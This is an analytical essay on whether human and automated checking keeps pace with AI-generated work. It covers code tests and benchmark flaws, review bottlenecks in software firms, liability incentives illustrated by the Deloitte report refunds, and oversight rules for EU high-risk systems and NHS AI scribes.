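Software should be the field outside mathematics where checking has the best chance of keeping up with AI. Few programs come with a proof that Lean could check, but compilers and tests return results within seconds or minutes, programmers routinely read each other's changes, and a company can usually undo a bad change.

### One change, from draft to release

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a seemingly simple task in which an AI agent had to write one function for printing warnings and use it for every warning in an existing program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning, but printed the remaining lines the old way.

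The code compiles and passes a test that compares the printed text, because the text is the same either way. But if a programmer later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first line of a long warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

Tests also miss requirements that nobody wrote down. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the example of a request to fix a bug in one part of a program when a similar part has the same bug. An agent that fixes only the part named in the request will pass a test written for that part.

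Next, a colleague reads the proposed change, called a pull request, and either approves it or asks for revisions. Someone who knows the program well might spot the problem with the warnings immediately. Security holes can be harder to see, and AI agents seem to leave a lot of them. Compagna (2026), in *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 passed the functional tests on 87.2% of coding tasks but the security tests on only 37.4%, so in about half of the tasks the code worked but wasn't secure. The test comes from Endor Labs, a security company with an interest in such results.

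Many companies then release a change to a small share of users and watch for errors. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. A fault that affects one request in 10,000 will appear once on the first day, on average, and has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Monitoring will probably catch it after the full release, and the company can then restore the old version.

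A security hole may cause no errors until someone attacks it, and restoring the old version won't recover stolen data. Monitoring won't catch badly written warnings either, and a programmer may lose an afternoon to them a year later.

### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail code that works. SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI coding, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model sees a problem's description and has to write code that passes hidden tests taken from the human solution. Epoch AI, a research group, once estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

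OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much worse result. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and the review found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different name would fail. Another problem described one bug, but its tests covered three.

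OpenAI chose to audit problems that models found hard, so the 59.4% flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Even if the 362 unaudited problems are all sound, the 82 flawed ones are 16% of the total 500. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would then score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Some models had also seen answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them mentioned a feature that the project added in a later release.

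OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too, some because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Leading models had scored up to 80.3% on the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

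A company's own tests can have the same faults, although its programmers can correct a bad test when they find one. Benchmark tests are probably worse than average in one respect, because programmers wrote them to check one particular solution rather than every solution that would work.

### What a maintainer would accept

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes to merge into its code. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. Even after adjusting for inconsistent reviewing, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

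The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore adjusted each model's approval rate by dividing it by 68%, so a 34% approval rate becomes 50%.

Some rejections concerned style or project conventions. In others, the change didn't fix the problem or broke something else, which the tests should have caught. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after feedback. METR expects better instructions would solve many of the quality problems.

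METR's maintainers also reviewed changes that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and found acceptable ones for only one problem. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, possibly because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, while a maintainer may reject a working solution because it's badly written. The maintainers also covered only three of the 12 projects.

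FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026 by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, is designed to build the maintainer's judgement into the test. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the marking criteria. A maintainer would refuse a change that fails any of the criteria marked as "blockers", so it scores zero. Other changes get a weighted score that also reflects qualities such as readability, which an AI model grades.

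At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Fable's score of 49.1% isn't the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. At least 49.1% of the changes must have cleared every blocker, since no change can score more than 100%, and the real share is probably higher because few changes get full marks. People wouldn't score 100% either. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, and Cognition's reviewers often found subtle faults in the merged changes.

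The stricter marking also shows larger differences between models. Eight models scored between 43.9% and 54.6% on the previous version of FrontierCode, and between 17.7% and 45.5% on this one. A firm that picks a cheap model because it scores nearly as well as expensive ones on an easier test may leave its reviewers with far more errors to catch.

### From 19% slower to probably faster

In METR's best-known trial, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). AI tools have changed too much since then for this result to describe programming in late 2026, though people still quote it.

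METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Developers chose which tasks to submit, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Other developers refused to join, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but can't say by how much.

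### Longer queues, but no more bugs

AI may greatly speed up writing code but do little for the company, because someone still has to review the code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI tools raised the number of saved changes by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

The most detailed evidence on review comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). The paper compares firms that adopted AI tools at different times, using records from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but had no significant effect on the number of tasks completed.

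They updated the paper in November with data up to August 2026, this time for 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a programmer's blog post, gives the new figures:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time a reviewer actively spends | +58.5% |
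| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Tasks completed | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Bug reports per developer | no significant change |

The new estimate is a 13.7% rise in completed tasks, although the August version had ruled out a rise of more than 12%. Agents may have improved over those months, or the estimate may have changed because the set of firms was different.

In the office example, reviewers with too much to read let some documents through unread. These firms seem to have made the code wait instead. They also moved people's time from coding to reviewing. Chen and Stratton estimate that work on coding fell by 22.7% and work on reviewing rose by 43.4%. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites 3.2 hours of review a week for developers at Google and 6.4 for open-source developers. A 43.4% rise would add about 1.4 hours to the Google figure and 2.8 to the open-source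 figure.

If the number of developers stayed about the same, 35.7% more pull requests with no more bug reports means about a quarter fewer reports per pull request. This is some of the best evidence from any field that human review can still work when there is more to check. Woodruff had written that most teams end up approving changes without really reviewing them, but he withdrew the claim two days later, after reading the paper.

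He reasonably cautions that firms that pay to analyse their own engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that the number of bug reports is a poor guide to outages, on which the paper has no data. Bugs in recent code may also not have surfaced yet.

One of the 21 engineers the economists interviewed did describe outages caused by AI-generated changes. That engineer's company now requires a senior colleague to approve any AI-generated code. This probably makes each check better, but it gives more work to the people with the least time to spare. Firms can't easily hire more of them, because new employees need time to learn the code. In the Jellyfish data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. *Agents, Code Reviews, and the Bottleneck Shift, Oh My!*, a post from the makers of the database RavenDB, describes the same shift towards review in a team of a few dozen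 developers working on an 18-year-old program.

### AI reviewers

As well as creating work for reviewers, AI can review code, write tests and look for old bugs. In the November data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

In *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput*, Ng credits AI review with 39% fewer requests for revisions and 20% fewer bugs per developer on the team at Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring such gains. But developers who used the tool also submitted pull requests 82% smaller than those of developers who didn't. Small changes are easier to get right and to review, so the tool may explain only part of the gains.

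OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro is better evidence, because engineers also reviewed the same tasks. AI agents read the code, ran the tests and examined failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. It was worst at finding tests that checked too little, which it identified as the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. OpenAI still concludes that flaws in tests are easier to find than they were even a short time ago, because agents can examine every task in depth.

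While checking FrontierCode's tasks, one of Cognition's agents also found a security hole in code that an open-source project had already merged. A person confirmed it, and the company told the maintainers. Finds like this add to the total amount of checking, because nobody was going to spend days rereading code that seemed to work.

Tests written by AI also need checking, and part of this is easy to automate. FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the unfixed program, where they ought to fail. A test that passes both before and after the fix doesn't show that the fix works. But an agent that misunderstood the request can write the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will then pass. An AI reviewer may also share the AI author's mistakes, as other AI judges do.

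Firms have a strong reason to speed up review. In Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, if review stays at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as much as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers will speed up review by approving more changes automatically. Automatic approval and better tools would both reduce the average time to approval, so a drop in that average can't show which was responsible.

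### What to measure

A firm needs to know its catch rate, the share of bugs its reviewers catch, to tell whether review is getting better or just lighter. It could measure this by planting bugs in ordinary pull requests. Sixty planted bugs per quarter would usually be enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. The firm could also run its AI reviewer on the same changes and count the bugs that only the AI found and the hours people spent on its false alarms.

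It would also have to trace each outage, security hole and serious bug back to the change that caused it, and record whether AI wrote that change and who, if anyone, read it. If AI-written changes double over a year and the serious bugs traced to them rise by a tenth, checking is catching up with deployment, but if those bugs triple, it is falling further behind. Researchers would need these records from many firms, including ones that don't buy analytics software, and would have to wait at least a year for slow faults to appear. Even that may be too short for security holes, which can go unnoticed for years.

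## Who bears the cost of unchecked output, and what the rules require

A software company that releases a faulty change usually has to fix its own product, so it has a reason to keep reviewing code. A consultancy that sells a faulty report may never hear about the fault. It saves time by not checking, and the client bears most of the harm. Similarly, a lawyer who cites cases without reading them leaves the checking to opposing counsel and the judge, and a wrong dose in a clinical note harms the patient.

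### When liability makes a check worthwhile

Suppose one in ten of a consultancy's AI-drafted reports contains a serious error that costs the client $30,000. A proper check takes ten hours at $100 an hour and catches 80% of these errors, so each check costs the firm $1,000 and saves the client $2,400 on average (0.1 × 0.8 × $30,000). Skipping the check saves the firm $1,000 but leaves the firm and client together $1,400 worse off on average.

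The firm's choice depends on how often someone finds an error later, and on what the firm then has to pay:

| What the firm pays for an error that someone finds | Share of errors found | What a $1,000 check saves the firm | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund of a fifth of the fee ($10,000) | 50% | $400 | No |
| Damages with a cap of $20,000 | 50% | $800 | No |
| Full damages ($30,000) | 50% | $1,200 | Yes |
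| Full damages ($30,000) | 25% | $600 | No |

Even if courts award full damages, checking saves the firm money in this example only if at least 42% of errors are found. If only a quarter are found, a court would have to award more than $50,000 for a $30,000 loss to have the same effect. The table leaves out damage to the firm's reputation, which may matter more to it than any refund, but errors that nobody finds don't cause that damage either.

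The firm is liable, but an individual employee decides how closely to read a draft. Fahn and Li, in an essay for a University of Hong Kong research centre, argue that employers judge people by the documents and slides they produce. AI makes these easy to produce, while checking them takes time and leaves little visible result. Polished writing used to be a rough sign of effort, but managers can no longer rely on it. Fahn and Li conclude that staff will neglect checking as long as their pay and promotion depend on what they produce.

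They offer no data, but a formal model reaches a similar conclusion. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) assume that workers choose how much to delegate and how hard to check, and bear the burden of that effort themselves. A tiny difference in how well two workers can verify AI output may lead to very different behaviour. One checks carefully and does better work than before, while the other delegates too much and does worse work from the employer's point of view, even if the AI improves the chance of success on the task itself. Neither has automation bias, so warning staff about it wouldn't solve the problem.

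An employer could reward good checking instead. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, argues that reviewers paid mainly for speed will approve almost anything, and that they should be accountable for the important errors they miss. But many missed errors are discovered late or never. Planting known errors, as described earlier, would let a firm reward reviewers for what they catch without waiting for a client to complain.

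### The Deloitte refund

In December 2024, the Australian government hired Deloitte for A$440,000 (about US$290,000) to review the computer system behind the Targeted Compliance Framework, a set of welfare rules. The government published the 237-page report in July 2025.

Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the Deloitte report credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book outside her field. He told The Associated Press that either AI had made the book up or it was "the world's best kept secret" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

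The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations heard about the problem from a journalist on 22 August, according to emails it later released. The journalist listed two books that Crawford had never written, one of them cited on five pages. Deloitte then acknowledged that it had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. The department had agreed to AI tools for analysing computer code, but nobody had told it about these other uses. Deloitte admitted breaking its own policy on informing clients.

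The department asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the contract, and Deloitte agreed. A senator called for a full refund.

Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since a false footnote needn't undermine an analysis of computer code. But Deloitte's own chief risk officer oversaw the review behind this assurance. The department had warned that the errors could damage the analysis's credibility, and a client who can't trust the references has to recheck the rest of the report too.

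The error came to light because a specialist happened to read the report and knew the supposed author's work. Without such a reader, Deloitte would probably have kept the whole fee. The firm's letters carry a standard notice that a professional standards scheme limits its liability, so the cap in the example is plausible.

A year later, Western Australia asked Deloitte for a refund on a A$166,000 study of university mergers. Critics on Reddit had been the first to point out its invented references. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that *Guardian Australia* then found wrong totals in an appendix, including two costs that came to A$659 million but were listed as A$399 million. That error could have been caught with a spreadsheet but not with a citation lookup. The state government said it had been told that the errors didn't change the findings.

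Clients don't always pursue errors in the reports they commission. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a Deloitte health report for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. Brake (2026), in *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, reports that a watchdog said it had no power to investigate the firm's use of AI in a C$1.6 million report. Brake also reports that Deloitte had helped the government write its response to press questions. A government that has published a bad report is embarrassed too, so it may be slow to look for more errors.

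KPMG and PwC had similar problems in 2026. Big consultancies produce many reports, so we can't tell from a few scandals how often their checks fail. But in both Australian cases, outsiders found the errors after the client had accepted the work.

### Poor work passed to colleagues

Inside a company, colleagues often receive the unchecked output. BetterUp, which sells coaching to employers, surveyed 1,150 US desk workers with Stanford's Social Media Lab about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't good enough to use. *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% had received some in the past month. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 53% admitted sending it at least sometimes, and that each incident took the recipient 1 hour 56 minutes. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or $9 million a year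 for a company of 10,000.

Most of that cost would exist without AI. BetterUp scientist Alex Liebscher says in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that recipients spend about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI. If cost is proportional to time, AI accounts for about $32 of the $186, and $1.5 million of the $9 million. The estimate also excludes the sender's time. If AI saved the sender an hour, the company would still gain 40 minutes overall, though the recipient would lose 20.

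Workday's *Stop Chasing AI Speed* estimates that employees spend about 37% of the time AI saves them on rework. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, presents this as a warning, but the estimate still leaves employees with about 63% of the time saved.

Surveys like these depend on people's impressions of how they spend their time, which can be badly wrong. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) notes that the developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them 20% faster, although it had slowed them down.

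*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) measured the work directly and found that AI's effect on speed depends on how people use it. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than people without it, while those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and correct the output. However, they also tended to have less expertise, so the way they used AI may explain only some of the difference.

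In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 of roughly 990 respondents (18.9%) said that colleagues' use of AI had passed work on to the recipient. One objected to documents that arrive with a request to verify the AI content, as if the sender were "subcontracting the work to ME". The answers don't show how many hours this work takes.

Average savings per task can hide the time lost to a few bad errors. If AI saves half an hour on each of 20 drafts, a firm gains ten hours, but if one draft later needs six hours of repairs, the gain falls to four. *Queue &amp; AI* (2026) uses a theoretical model to show how average savings can overstate an organisation's gain in this way, and recommends that researchers also count later rework. The software firms in Chen and Stratton's study are a more hopeful example. Their reviewers spent longer on each change, but bug reports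 didn't rise. The independent evidence supports the claim that AI moves work to reviewers and recipients, but gives no reliable figure for how much.

### Europe's postponed oversight rule

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse a result, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by biometrics such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, migration and border work.

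These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Where laws on medical devices or similar products already contain comparable AI rules, the Commission can limit the Act's application to avoid duplication.

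Even then, most of the documents discussed so far will fall outside Article 14, because writing a consultancy report or answering a search query isn't normally a high-risk use. The article also sets no minimum for how long a review must take or what share of errors it must catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle such a requirement. An inspector can confirm that a system has a stop button, but would have to watch the overseer deal with a real or planted fault to learn whether they would press it in time.

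### Scribes in the NHS

England's rules for AI scribes already apply, and they rely heavily on the clinician. The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on 29 July 2026. Under it, software that only transcribes or summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Software that suggests diagnoses, or that orders tests without a clinician's approval, is a medical device and must meet the device regulations.

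NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells NHS organisations to appoint a clinical safety officer, prepare a safety case and a hazard log, and make sure users review and approve every output before anyone acts on it. Organisations must also keep auditing notes, using data they collect independently of the manufacturer. Pilots can last no more than four months and don't exempt a supplier from the rules. A national registry lists suppliers, but they certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

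NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the regulator, also asks boards to have clear incident reporting and contracts that let them audit suppliers, including when the AI model changes. If hospitals do all this, they will produce the evidence on signed notes that researchers currently lack.

The Royal College of Physicians criticised the regulator's decision, warning in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that responsibility for errors will fall more heavily on clinicians and hospitals. It also objected that two similar products could face different rules because their makers advertise them differently. A month later, the patient watchdog Healthwatch England reported that scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong. There were then 27 scribes in use and none came under device regulation, according to Stanciuc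 (2026) in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

The change removed less independent checking than the dispute suggests. Suppliers previously needed at least Class I registration to join the registry. This is the lowest class, and HSJ, a health service trade journal, describes it as self-certified. Only devices in Class IIa and above must be certified by an outside body.

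If an AI scribe's error harms a patient, the hospital may be liable, though NHS England suggests using contracts to share the risk with the supplier. NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes, says the schemes cover care involving AI and that a manufacturer may also be liable when its system fails. The schemes protect patients who bring a successful claim, but they give hospitals less reason to check the scribe's output than if each hospital had to pay the full cost itself.

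### What each remedy adds

| Remedy | Effect on coverage | Effect on catch rate | Effect on incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional responsibility | Someone must check every document | Small, unless the person has time | Strong where errors come to light |
| Vendor liability | None | None, but drafts may improve | Vendors fix faults; users may relax |
| Insurance terms | Can make checking a condition of cover | Can require tested reviewers | Depends on premiums and exclusions |
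| Required attestation | Creates a record of checking | Small | Makes it harder to plead ignorance |
| Independent testing before purchase | None for later outputs | Shows reviewers where to look | Rewards accurate products |
| Random audits | Adds a small sample | Measures it | Strong if errors have consequences |
| Incident reporting | None | Reveals what reviewers miss | Weak if reporters fear blame |
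| Limits on volume | Raises the share checked | Allows more time per document | Small |

A vendor can correct a recurring fault once for all its customers, while each clinician can correct only their own notes. That is a good argument for making vendors pay for some of the harm, but if they paid for all of it, users would have less reason to read the drafts. Catalini and colleagues favour liability rules that make firms bear the cost of rare but severe failures. They also expect firms to compete by guaranteeing results, an arrangement Catalini calls "liability as a service" in his interview with Murray.

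Such guarantees are a form of insurance, which can either weaken or strengthen the incentive to check. A firm that pays the same premium whether or not anyone reads its reports gains nothing by reading them. An insurer could base a discount on the measured share of errors a firm catches, or refuse to cover AI output that nobody has read. Refusing cover puts the risk back on the firm, but it could leave an injured client with nothing if the firm can't pay.

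Independent testing helps buyers who can't test products themselves. Two Ontario doctors argue for it in *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, published in Healthy Debate. They note that only nine of the 20 scribe vendors the province approved had supplied an independent security audit, and that journalists caught one approved vendor using testimonials from nonexistent doctors.

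Random audits make liability work better because they find errors that would otherwise stay hidden. In the consultancy example, clients find only a quarter of the errors, so the firm has too little reason to check its reports, even if it has to pay full damages. If an auditor also examined a third of the reports and caught 80% of the errors in them, the share found would rise to 45%, just enough to make checking profitable for the firm. The audits would cost about $333 per report when averaged over all the reports, well below the $1,400 gain from checking.

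### A signature without the time to read

One objection to professional responsibility, and a strong one when an employer sets the workload, is that a required signature makes someone answerable without giving them time to check. At two minutes per note, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day needs 40 minutes for checking. The NHS letter makes users responsible for reviewing everything the scribe produces, but it also lists capacity for more appointments as a hoped-for benefit. If a hospital fills all the saved time with patients, clinicians lose the time for review but still sign every note.

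Responsibility works better if it also falls on whoever decides the volume. The letter partly does this by giving boards their own duties, but it sets no minimum time for review. A hospital could reserve the 40 minutes in the schedule or limit the number of AI drafts per clinician. Limits can also block good work, as researchers complained of arXiv's cap, so they suit cases where nobody can add reviewers quickly. A signature has some value even without extra time, because it gives professionals grounds to refuse a workload they can't check safely.

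### When rules delay a useful tool

Heavy rules can also do harm by delaying tools that would reduce errors, as the Kenyan clinics described earlier show. HSJ reports that NHS leaders wanted a faster roll-out of scribes because they could free a lot of doctors' time. The Royal College of Physicians replies that failures could destroy confidence and force stricter rules later.

The value of testing a tool before adopting it depends largely on how quickly someone would notice a bad one. Suppose a hospital writes 50,000 notes a year, and a new AI scribe will either lower or raise the share with a serious error by one percentage point. If the scribe is good, a six-month test would delay its use and leave 250 faulty notes that it would have prevented. If the scribe is bad, adopting it without a test would add 1,500 faulty notes if nobody noticed the problem for three years. Assuming the test is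 always accurate, it prevents more errors than it causes whenever the chance of a bad scribe is above one in seven.

If the hospital audits notes from the first day and would withdraw a bad scribe after six months, the harm from a bad scribe falls to 250 faulty notes, and the test is worth its delay only if the scribe is more likely to be bad than good. Rules that require audits and incident reports can therefore justify lighter rules before release, if hospitals carry out the audits and can withdraw the tool. This argument doesn't apply to errors that could kill someone before the first audit, or to harms that take years to appear.
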